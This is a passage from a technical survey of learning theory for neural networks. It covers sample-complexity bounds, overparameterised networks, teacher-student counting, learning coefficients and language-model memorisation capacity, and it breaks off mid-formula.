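Wei and colleagues therefore ask for an approximation that needs an amount of data that depends on the complexity of the target instead of the width of the network. They call a family of networks a statistically meaningful approximation of a class of targets, with error ε and m examples, if a single surrogate loss works for every target in the class. This means that, with probability at least 0.99, the network that minimises the average surrogate loss on m random examples has a true error of at most ε. The surrogate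 can depend on all the network's weights as well as its output, so it can include a penalty on unstable solutions.

Ordinary approximation requires only that some network in the family be close to the target function. The superexpressive networks described earlier can approximate every continuous function in this sense, but no finite sample is enough to choose suitable weights for all of those functions.

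The PAC criterion covers how many examples a class needs, but not whether a different family, such as ReLU networks, can approximate the functions in that class. The version that allows targets outside the class doesn't require a good approximation either. Statistically meaningful approximation requires that some network has nearly zero error and that the sample is large enough for the minimiser to have nearly zero error too.

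Suppose a surrogate loss is never smaller than the true loss, and every network's average surrogate loss on the sample is within η of its expected value. If some network has an expected surrogate loss of at most ε, its sample average is at most ε + η. The network that minimises the sample average can do no worse, so its expected surrogate loss, and therefore its true error, is at most ε + 2η. The hard part is finding a surrogate for which both ε and η are small.

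### The all-layer margin

Bartlett's margin depends only on the network's output. Wei and colleagues instead use the all-layer margin, which is the length of the smallest change to the weights, in all layers together, that makes the network misclassify an input x with label y. Their surrogate loss is 1 if the network already misclassifies x, 0 if the margin is at least γ, and decreases linearly in between.

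Moving the weights by some distance changes the margin by at most that distance. If two weight settings are within γε of each other, their surrogate losses therefore differ by at most ε on every input. The learner can treat such settings as the same, which makes an infinite class effectively finite.

To count the distinguishable settings, suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to at most α. A random draw like the one behind Barron's theorem works again. We draw k of the network's p parameters, choosing larger ones more often, and average the results to get an approximation of all the weights. The typical distance from the true weights is at most α/√k, so k = α²/(γε)² draws bring it down to γε. Each draw takes about log p bits to record. The number of examples that follows from this count is

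order (α²·log p)/(γ²·ε²),

plus a term of order 1/ε² and further logarithms. Squaring the number of parameters only doubles this bound, as long as α and γ stay the same.

### Circuits and correcting layers

The first application is to Boolean circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Wei and colleagues prove that ReLU networks give a statistically meaningful approximation of all circuits with s gates. The number of examples needed is polynomial in s and proportional to log(w·L)/ε², ignoring other logarithmic factors. Here w is the network's width and L is its number of layers, which must be proportional to the circuit's depth. The result holds for any distribution of inputs.

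The width can be much larger than the circuit needs. With ten layers, increasing the width from a thousand to a million units multiplies the number of weights by a million, but it multiplies log(w·L) by only 1.75. A bound based on the VC dimension would grow polynomially with the width. Wei and colleagues do not specify the degree of the polynomial in s, so their theorem can't be used to calculate a sample size. The theorem also limits the total weight α to the order of s, so the learner needs some idea of the circuit's size.

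The obvious translation of a circuit into a network doesn't work for this proof because its all-layer margin can be small. For example, suppose a simplified network has 100 layers that each multiply a single number by a weight of 1, and then subtracts 0.5 from the product. For an input of 1, it outputs 0.5, which is correctly positive. Lowering every weight to 0.993 reduces the product to 0.495 and makes the output negative. The length of that change is 0.007 × √100 = 0.07, so the margin is at most 0.07. For deeper chains, the margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the depth.

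Wei and colleagues fix this by inserting correcting layers. Two ReLUs can compute a function that is 0 below 1/3, 1 above 2/3 and a straight line in between. With this function after each layer of the chain, every weight could fall to 2/3 and the next layer would still receive exactly 1, so the margin is at least 1/3 at any depth. This calculation ignores changes to the correcting layers' own weights, but the full proof accounts for them.

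The same repair works for a whole circuit, because every intermediate value should be 0 or 1 and rounding removes small errors before they build up. This repair multiplies the number of layers by a constant and makes the all-layer margin at least one over a polynomial in s for every input.

A bound based on the product of the layers' norms would get worse after this repair, because the rounding function has a slope of 3 in its middle section, but the all-layer margin improves because the values that actually occur lie on the flat sections.

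### Long computations

A circuit for a program that runs for T steps has about T·log T gates, so the circuit theorem gives a sample size that grows polynomially with T. But a program that runs for many steps can still be short. A Turing machine, for example, follows a fixed table that lists the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move for each combination of internal state and symbol under its head.

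Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that a Turing machine with S states has a description length of order S·log S, whatever its running time. In their version, the head can read 0, 1 or a blank, write 0 or 1, and move left, move right or stay. A machine with 10 states has 30 table entries with 60 options each, so it takes 177 bits to describe. By the counting bound with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 1,270 examples are enough to learn any such machine, even if it runs for a trillion steps.

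That figure assumes that the learner searches through Turing machines. Wei and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that searches through transformers. Transformers give a statistically meaningful approximation of Turing machines that have k states and stop within T steps, using a number of examples polynomial in log T, k and the alphabet size.

In their construction, the transformer produces a vector for each step of the machine that encodes the state, the head's position and the symbol under the head. Ordinary ReLU layers apply the machine's transition table and compute the new position. The difficulty is finding the symbol now under the head, since the transformer has no tape. It uses attention to look for the most recent step at which the machine wrote to that position. If there is none, it reads the symbol from the input, or treats the position as blank if the input does not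 reach that far.

The transformer finds the right step by binary search, one bit at a time, which takes about log T attention layers, or about 20 for a million steps. Earlier constructions marked positions with numbers as small as one over a polynomial in T, so a tiny change to the weights could make the search find the wrong step. Wei and colleagues write each step number in binary instead, so all the intermediate values are bits. The same correcting layers then keep the margin from shrinking faster than a polynomial in log T.

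Standard bounds would have grown much faster with T. The transformer feeds its output vector back in at every step, so the family includes recurrent networks and has a VC dimension at least of order w·T. Norm bounds for recurrent networks contain the T-th power of a norm, which is about 10^43 if the norm is 1.01 and T is 10,000.

### Seeing the intermediate steps

Later work shows that the effect of T also depends on what the training examples contain. Joshi and colleagues study a fixed rule that adds one token at a time to a prompt, as a language model does, and gives its answer after T steps. Suppose each token is 0 or 1, and the class of possible rules has VC dimension v.

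If the examples show every step, m examples contain only m·T strings that the rule has to respond to. By Sauer's lemma, a sample size of order v·log T is enough for a fixed accuracy. If the examples show only the answers, the intermediate strings are unknown, and there are up to 2^T ways to continue each prompt. Applying the same lemma to m·2^T strings gives a sample size of order v·T. Joshi and colleagues prove that for some classes, every learner needs a sample size that grows linearly with T.

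Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the log T for examples that show every step. For any fixed class with a finite VC dimension, the number of examples needed therefore has a bound that does not depend on T. They also show that when examples give only the answers, the number needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class.

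Transformers are a special case because their VC dimension can grow with the length of the text they read. Yang and colleagues show that for a transformer with L layers and W weights, a sample size of order L·W·log(T·W)/ε is enough when the training data shows every step, apart from a factor of log(1/ε) and a term for δ. T counts both prompt and generated tokens. This upper bound applies to any transformer that reproduces every step in the training data. Their lower bound nearly matches it, so the logarithm is unavoidable for some transformers, and no cleverer use of those steps could greatly reduce the worst-case requirement.

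With limited precision, the counting bound does not depend on T, even when the examples show only answers, because running a rule for longer does not create new rules.

All these guarantees assume that the learner finds a network that minimises the stated loss or fits all the examples. Wei and colleagues say that minimising their all-layer margin loss exactly is computationally intractable, although earlier experiments found that minimising it approximately improved accuracy on new data. Barron's bound requires the best least-squares fit over all allowed weights, but the theorem gives no procedure for finding it.

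## Networks with more parameters than training examples

Barron's trade-off gives a best width for each sample size, but many networks in use are wide enough to have more parameters than training examples. Such an overparameterised network can often fit every example exactly, in which case it is called an interpolator. The bounds based on parameter count and VC dimension require more examples than the training set contains, so they guarantee nothing for these networks. Many of the networks still predict well on new inputs.

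### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random class and trained the same networks again with the same method and settings. Random labels have no connection with the pictures, so a network trained on them has an expected accuracy of no more than 10% on new pictures. The table shows the results of training without data augmentation or weight penalties.

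| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

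Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without new tuning. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so they helped but were not the main reason it generalised.

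Zhang and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each, so memorising a sample doesn't require the deep constructions described earlier. To build such a network, we choose a direction along which no two examples coincide and order the examples along it. Each ReLU switches on just before one example, so we can set its output weight to fit that example's label without changing the outputs for earlier examples. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

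These experiments show that the parameter count does not explain why the networks generalised. A bound that depends only on the network, the sample size and the training error is the same for true and random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network had no training error and a true error of about 90%, so a valid bound of this kind must allow for an error that large with true labels too. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both give such bounds. Rademacher complexity does not depend on the true labels, and it is close to 1 for networks that can fit random ones.

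For 10% error, the rule of thumb W/ε gives a sample size of 16.5 million for the small Inception network, 330 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The theorems behind such rules guarantee success above a certain sample size but don't imply failure below it.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that a uniform bound can fail even if it covers only the small part of the hypothesis class that training reaches. In their simplest example, one direction of the input reveals the label and very many other directions contain random noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent learns the useful direction, along with some of the noise in each training example. On a new example the noise terms mostly cancel, so the classifier is nearly always right. Reversing the noise in every training example produces a sample that is exactly as likely as the first, but the original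 classifier gets nearly all of it wrong. A uniform bound limits the gap between training and true error for every classifier that training might return, on every typical sample, so it has to cover this classifier on the reversed sample, where the gap is almost 1.

The trade-off between approximation and estimation error also changes once networks are large enough to fit the sample. In 2019 Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal gave the name double descent to a pattern in which the test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak near the size that just fits the data, and then falls again. We can calculate the effect of label noise for least squares with 100 examples, p weights and independent, normally distributed inputs, if the learner takes the smallest weights whenever several settings fit exactly. The noise adds p/(99 − p) times its variance to the expected squared error when p is below 99,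 and 100/(p − 101) times its variance when p is above 101. The factor is about 1 for 50 weights, 98 for 98 weights, 1 for 200 weights and 0.11 for 1,000. Near the peak, fitting the noisy labels usually takes very large weights, whereas a larger model can fit them with many small ones. The total error need not keep falling as the model grows, because choosing the smallest weights also shrinks the part of the solution that matches the target.

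### Counting the teacher's weights

Norm-based bounds are one attempt to replace the parameter count. Another approach keeps the count but applies it to a different network. Suppose a small network, the teacher, generates the labels, and the learner trains a larger network, the student, on them. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved that for one kind of learner, the number of examples sufficient for learning depends mostly on the teacher's size.

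Their learner uses a procedure called Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws all the student's weights at random until the network fits the whole training sample. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the same function as the teacher. The probability that none of the first k draws matches the teacher is (1 − p)^k, which is at most e^(−pk). So (1/p)·ln(2/δ) draws include a match with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

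A match fits every sample the teacher could label, so the search ends by the time it reaches one. The learner is then choosing from a finite list of functions, and because the draws don't depend on the data, the list counts as fixed in advance. The counting bound applies, with the length of the list in place of |H|. After some simplification, Buzaglo and colleagues get

m ≥ (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε.

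With at least that many examples, the network has a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Now suppose the teacher is the 221-weight network and the student has the same 20 inputs but 1,000 hidden units, which gives it 22,001 parameters. Each parameter takes one of 256 values, including zero, with equal probability. The student computes the teacher's function if its first 10 hidden units match the teacher's, its output unit has the teacher's threshold and 10 output weights, and its other 990 output weights are zero. These conditions fix 221 + 990 = 1,211 parameters. The other 20,790 can have any values, because they belong to hidden units whose output weights are zero.

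The probability p is therefore at least 256^(−1,211), and ln(1/p) is at most 6,715. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 67,000 examples are enough. Applying the counting bound to all 22,001 of the student's parameters gives 1.22 million examples. If we knew in advance to use 10 hidden units, we would need 12,300. Each further hidden unit in the student adds about 55 examples to the new bound, compared with 1,220 if we count all its parameters.

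The bound could be slightly lower, since any 10 of the 1,000 hidden units, in any order, can reproduce the teacher's units. If the teacher's units are all different and all in use, counting all these choices multiplies p by about 10^30, which lowers the bound by only 690 examples.

### Why redundant weights help

Drawing the student's weights uniformly at random makes some functions far more likely than others. If 10 hidden units are enough to compute a function, most of the student's weights are free to vary, so many weight settings produce that function. A function that needs all 1,000 units fixes nearly every weight, so its probability can be tens of thousands of orders of magnitude smaller.

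Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with computer programs. Suppose we draw 1,000 random bits and run them as a program, ignoring everything after the first end marker. A program that takes 50 bits, including the marker, has probability at least 2^(−50), because the other 950 bits don't matter. If we instead draw uniformly from a list of all valid programs of up to 1,000 bits, every program has the same tiny probability, however short it is. The benefit therefore depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions.

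Deeper students need more weights to be zero. If the teacher has two hidden layers of 10 units each and the student has two of 1,000, the 10 units used in the student's second layer must each have zero weights from the 990 unused units in the first. The conditions then fix 11,221 parameters, and the bound rises to about 622,000 examples. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the bound falls if each hidden unit has its own multiplier, as in some common normalisation methods. Setting the multiplier and threshold of an unused ReLU to zero switches it off, whatever its incoming weights. The conditions then fix 4,312 parameters, and about 239,000 examples are enough. A bound that counted all the parameters of the student without multipliers would be 56.7 million examples.

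The result also limits the fraction of interpolators that are bad. With 100,000 examples in the one-hidden-layer case, the weight settings that fit the sample but have a true error of 10% or more almost certainly make up less than 10^(−237) of all the settings that fit. The result avoids the objection of Nagarajan and Kolter because it allows bad interpolators to exist and shows that a random draw will hardly ever produce one.

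The teacher only has to exist, and the learner doesn't need to know it. Compression bounds, by contrast, require a short description of the trained network itself. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be to account for real results on ImageNet. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 2-bit weights and 30% error, the bound would hold if the labels came from a teacher with an eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists. The proofs also cover only two-class problems, and if the teacher gets some labels wrong, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

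Some evidence suggests that ln(1/p) is close to the number of examples a random learner needs, and not merely an upper bound. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, studied a learner that is less likely to draw a network the larger its squared error on the sample. Let q be the probability that a network with random weights is already closely aligned with the target. They show that learning is likely only if the number of examples is at least of order κ·ln(1/q), where κ sets how much error the learner tolerates. This bound becomes uninformative as κ approaches zero, the case of exact fitting. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that a constant should replace κ there, but have not proved it.

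### Every network that minimises the loss

A random draw can avoid rare bad interpolators, but a training method might produce them more often. In *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore proved a guarantee for every network that minimises the training loss. They consider networks with one hidden layer and all parameters between −1 and 1. The labels y are +1 or −1, and the loss for an output F(x) is ln(1 + e^(−y·F(x))), which keeps falling as an output with the correct sign grows in magnitude.

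Suppose a network with W₀ hidden units classifies every input correctly, with an output at least c away from zero. Yu and colleagues prove that a student with at least order W₀/(cε) units then has a true error of at most ε, with high probability, if the sample size is at least of order

(W₀ + c)²·n²·log(4n) / (c²·ε²),

plus a term for δ. Here n is the number of inputs, and the activation is a ReLU. The student's width has a lower limit but no upper limit, and it doesn't appear in the sample size.

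The width cancels because the error bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class divided by the margin, and both grow in proportion to W. The margin grows because a student of width W has room for about W/W₀ copies of the small network, whose summed outputs are W/W₀ times as large. The lowest possible loss is therefore very small, and a network that reaches it must have large margins on nearly all the examples.

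For fixed n, c and ε, the requirement is of order W₀². With 20 inputs, W₀ = 10, c = 1, ε = 0.1 and the unstated constants set to 1, it is about 21 million examples and at least 100 hidden units. The number of examples is far more than the 67,000 for a random draw, but it does not increase with the student's width. A similar guarantee covers networks whose training loss is within a constant factor of the minimum.

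Yu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every W₀ there is a distribution that a ReLU network with W₀ hidden units classifies perfectly, but on which some loss-minimising network does badly if the sample has fewer than order n·W₀ examples, where n is the number of inputs. Since n·W₀ is roughly the number of weights in the small network, in the worst case this kind of learner needs at least on the order of one example per weight in that network. It is not known where the true requirement lies between n·W₀ and its square.

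The right activation can make W₀ much smaller. Yu and colleagues use n points along a line with alternating labels, much like Telgarsky's. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the number of hidden units needed to classify them is again proportional to n, and so is the number of examples needed to be sure of generalising. With the activation sin(πx), one hidden unit can classify all the points. For large n, about 31 examples are then enough to give 99% confidence that every loss-minimising network with at least two hidden units classifies every point correctly. This result applies to one particular distribution, so it doesn't conflict with the infinite VC dimension of sine rules.

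Outliers in the data can also be a reason to make the student larger than the teacher. Yu and colleagues construct a distribution on which some network of width W₀ reaches 99% accuracy, but every network of that width that minimises the training loss on a large sample reaches at most 60%. The distribution contains a few outliers, which a small network can fit only by losing accuracy on the other examples, while a sufficiently wide network can fit both.

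Minimising a different loss, such as squared error, may not work. For some distributions and any sample size, a wide enough network can minimise squared error on the training examples and still give the right answer on at most half of new inputs.

### Recovering the target exactly

The guarantees so far allow an error of ε, but if the labels are exact real numbers, a finite sample can sometimes determine the whole function. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves this for a student network with weights drawn at random from all settings that fit the sample.

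Each example gives one equation that the weights must satisfy. A student with 22,001 parameters has a 22,001-dimensional space of weight settings, and each equation normally lowers the dimension of the solutions by one. Settings that compute the teacher's function satisfy every equation, so they always remain. In the running example, copying the teacher fixes 1,211 parameters, which leaves a set of at least 20,790 dimensions. After 1,212 examples, all the other solutions together have at most 20,789 dimensions. Like a line within a plane, they have probability zero of being hit by a random draw, so the student's true error is exactly zero.

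The figure of 1,212 is much smaller than 67,000 because an exact real number can contain unlimited information, whereas a binary label contains at most one bit. The theorem requires noiseless labels, inputs from a continuous distribution, and a smooth activation such as tanh or a sigmoid. It doesn't cover threshold units or ReLUs. Yoshida and colleagues show that if the weights are only close to an exact fit, the error is usually small but not zero.

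For deep networks without nonlinearities, their bound is the teacher's parameter count plus one, no matter how large the student is. They tested it by drawing 1,000 networks at random for each sample size, and the test losses were low once the sample reached the bound. They found a similar pattern for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on images of handwritten digits. In that test, however, they used a standard gradient method instead of random draws and could only estimate the dimensions.

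*Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an even smaller figure for the best case, in which the student already computes the target. The figure is the number of examples needed to rule out all other functions that small changes to the student's weights could produce, treating those changes as linear. A linear model with M independent weights always needs M examples. A network with one hidden layer of tanh units and no thresholds needs k(d + 1) examples, whatever its width, if the target has d inputs and requires k hidden units. With 10 units and 20 inputs, that is 210 examples, compared with 21,000 weights in a student of 1,000 units. Because the calculation assumes that the student already computes the target, it does not show that training from random weights would learn the target from 210 examples.

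### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the parameter count with a measure of how many weight settings are nearly optimal. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines it through the volume V(t) of weight settings whose expected loss is within t of the minimum. As t approaches zero,

V(t) is proportional to t^λ·(ln(1/t))^(r−1),

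where λ is the learning coefficient and r is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so a large share of weight settings are close to the best.

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) lists three conditions for a model to be regular: a single setting of the weights is best, it lies inside the allowed region, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from it. The settings whose loss is within t of the minimum then form an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √t, so its volume is proportional to t^(d/2).

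Neural networks often fail to meet these conditions because many different settings compute the same function. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a·b, where the weights a and b are each between −1 and 1, and the target is always zero. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 fits the target exactly. If the loss is (ab)², V(t) is 4√t·(1 + ½·ln(1/t)), so λ is 1/2 and r is 2. For a regular model with the loss a² + b², V(t) is πt and λ is 1. At t = 0.0001, the near-optimal settings fill 5.6% of the square for the first model and 0.008% for the regular model.

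The coefficient λ affects how many examples a Bayesian learner needs. Such a learner averages the predictions of all weight settings, giving more influence to those that fit the data better. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains Watanabe's formula, in which the learner's expected error after n examples is λ/n plus terms that shrink faster. This error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so the number of examples needed for a given error is roughly proportional to the parameter count. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller.

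For the student with 1,000 hidden units, d/2 is about 11,000. If the units are smooth, fixing 1,211 parameters is enough to copy the teacher, so λ is at most 1,211/2 (about 606). The leading term of the formula then falls to 0.1 after at most 6,055 examples, whereas about 110,000 would be needed if the model were regular. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a general formula for upper bounds on λ in networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations of this type.

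*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ to description length. Describing a regular model accurately enough for n examples takes about (d/2)·ln n nats, because each of the d weights needs a precision of about 1/√n. For a singular model, λ replaces d/2 in this formula too, so the model can be compressed much more than its parameter count suggests.

The formula describes what happens as the sample grows while the network stays fixed. It doesn't specify how large the sample must be for the smaller terms to become negligible, so the figure of 6,055 is only a rough guide. For networks too large to analyse by hand, researchers estimate a local version of λ around the weights that training found. This estimate describes one trained solution rather than the whole Bayesian average.

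### Random sampling and gradient training

Nobody trains useful networks by drawing random weights. For the student above, the guarantee limits the expected number of draws only to 2^9,688. Practical training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. The results for random draws are relevant to it if gradient descent tends to find typical interpolators, an idea known as the volume hypothesis. In the version given by *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the relative volume of different regions of weight space mainly determines which networks gradient descent produces, apart from their loss.

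In early experiments, reported in 2022, Chiang and colleagues found that random interpolators generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in 2024 and found random interpolators worse. They attributed the earlier result to the choice of initialisation and loss scaling. Their samples had at most 32 examples, because the number of random draws needed to find an interpolator rises quickly with the sample size. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) used much larger samples and estimated volumes indirectly, with methods from molecular simulation. In many of its tests, typical interpolators did at least as well as carefully trained networks.

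In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested sample sizes in between. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, on small images of digits and clothing. They estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk through the settings designed to spend equal time at every combination. Some runs took about three weeks. The table gives test accuracies for their basic network on the digits.

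| Training images | Typical random interpolator | Gradient descent, whole sample | Gradient descent, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Across all their networks and both sets of images, gradient training was ahead by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. The gap did not shrink at every step, but a plausible explanation for the earlier disagreement is that gradient descent has a useful bias when data are scarce, which matters less as the data rule out more alternatives. Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with binary weights differ from the usual kind.

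In these tests, random sampling did worse than gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the difference can be extreme. Their learner has to reconstruct a matrix of low rank, meaning one with a simple structure, from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. It represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, like a neural network without nonlinearities. As the layers get wider, the entries of a random product behave increasingly like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. Guess and Check then does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the matrix in a two-layer version of the problem, given suitable measurements.

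Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices, suitably normalised, is usually close to a matrix of rank one. Alexander and colleagues prove that if the target has rank one, the probability that Guess and Check fails falls in inverse proportion to depth. In their experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, Guess and Check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh units.

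The result for wide layers is compatible with the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues, which also requires more examples as the student gets wider. If the student gains hidden units while the sample stays at 67,000 examples, their guarantee soon stops applying. Gradient descent may still work at that width, but a proof has to use the path that training takes through weight space, which neither the teacher's parameter count nor the volume of good solutions describes.

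## Measuring how much information a trained language model holds

The Occam bound can give even a large network a good guarantee if someone finds a short description of its trained weights. Whether a language model with billions of parameters has such a description depends on how much information its weights hold.

### Bits per parameter

Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on random facts or sequences, which it can only learn by memorising. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, which together contain about 48 bits. They used a model's accuracy on these facts to calculate the smallest number of bits it must be storing.

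Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When useless text outnumbered useful text seven to one in the training data, models that saw each fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much as they did without the useless text. With a special marker in front of the useful text, they stored half as much.

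Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025, *How much do language models memorize?*) trained language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits. A model that gives a sequence probability p can compress it to about −log₂ p bits with arithmetic coding, a standard method. Since the sequences have no pattern, any reduction below 704 bits must come from information the model stored about that sequence. If a trained model compresses a sequence to 100 bits, the model holds 604 bits of information about that sequence.

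Transformers with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters were trained on training sets of increasing size. The total saving rose with the size of the set and then levelled off, on average at 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision therefore raised the capacity by only 9%. On ordinary text, the test loss peaked when the information in the training set was close to the model's capacity and then fell for larger sets, as in double descent.

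These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also tested adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a frozen model. With almost the same number of trainable parameters, adapters on the attention layers stored 2.03 bits per parameter, while those on the other layers stored 3.06.

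Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random binary sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels. In both experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models trained on one set of random sequences memorised a second set faster. Their largest one-layer model learned some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

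Measured capacity also depends on which parameters one counts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts without a mistake. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but its embedding table, which had one row of weights for each entity in the facts, grew with the data. If one leaves out the table, the network seems to do far better than a fixed number of bits per parameter.

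For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the network had 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 in it. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so storing them only in the parameters outside the table would require 152 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest sets. These results also needed careful tuning. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed outside the table grew faster than the number of facts.

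All these figures are lower bounds on capacity, because better training might store more. The memorising networks of Vardi and colleagues show that a weight can hold far more than four bits if someone chooses its digits deliberately. Still, the measurements suggest how little of its training data a language model could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store less than 0.002 bits per training token.

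We can't simply put 3.6 bits per parameter into the counting bound, because the bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the whole trained model, and a weight that stores 3.6 bits about the data may take more bits than that to write down. A model trained on ordinary text may also hold much less information than its capacity allows.

### From a code to a guarantee

As in the Occam bound, let L(h) be the number of bits that describe the model h in a code fixed before the data arrive. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model h satisfies

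R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√[(L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

Here R̂(h) is the average loss on n independent training examples and R(h) is the expected loss on a new one. Unlike the earlier version, this one doesn't require the model to fit the sample perfectly.

This formula is a simple case of a PAC-Bayes bound. Such bounds cover learners that draw a model at random from a learned distribution, and they measure complexity by how far that distribution is from a prior fixed before the learner sees the data. If the learner returns a single model with prior probability 2^(−L(h)), that distance is L(h)·ln 2.

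The description length L(h) doesn't have to include anything that was fixed before the sample was drawn. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses this to give guarantees for models that judge whether another model's output is safe. One of these judges is built on a frozen model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and training adjusts one number per layer. At 2 bits each, these numbers take 64 bits, but a separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512. The paper uses one scale for all layers instead, which cuts the description from 576 bits to 80.

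With a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula above then requires about 3,000 examples, instead of about 20,200, to limit the gap between true and training loss to 0.1. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter version of the formula. The 8 billion frozen parameters add nothing to the description, but only if nobody used the same examples to train or choose the original model.

### A bound for language models

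The formula is harder to apply to a language model trained from scratch. The tokens in a document depend on each other, so the independent examples have to be whole documents. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Earlier researchers obtained a bound better than random guessing by compressing models more than 100-fold, which badly damaged the models' performance.

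Finzi and colleagues work with single tokens instead. At each position in the training text, they compare the model's loss on the actual next token with its expected loss if that token were redrawn after the same preceding text. These differences tend to cancel out even though the tokens depend on each other, so the sample size becomes D, the number of training tokens.

They measure loss in nats, as −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct token (one nat is 1.44 bits). For a model with a vocabulary of V tokens, the bound is

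expected loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap,

where the complexity term is

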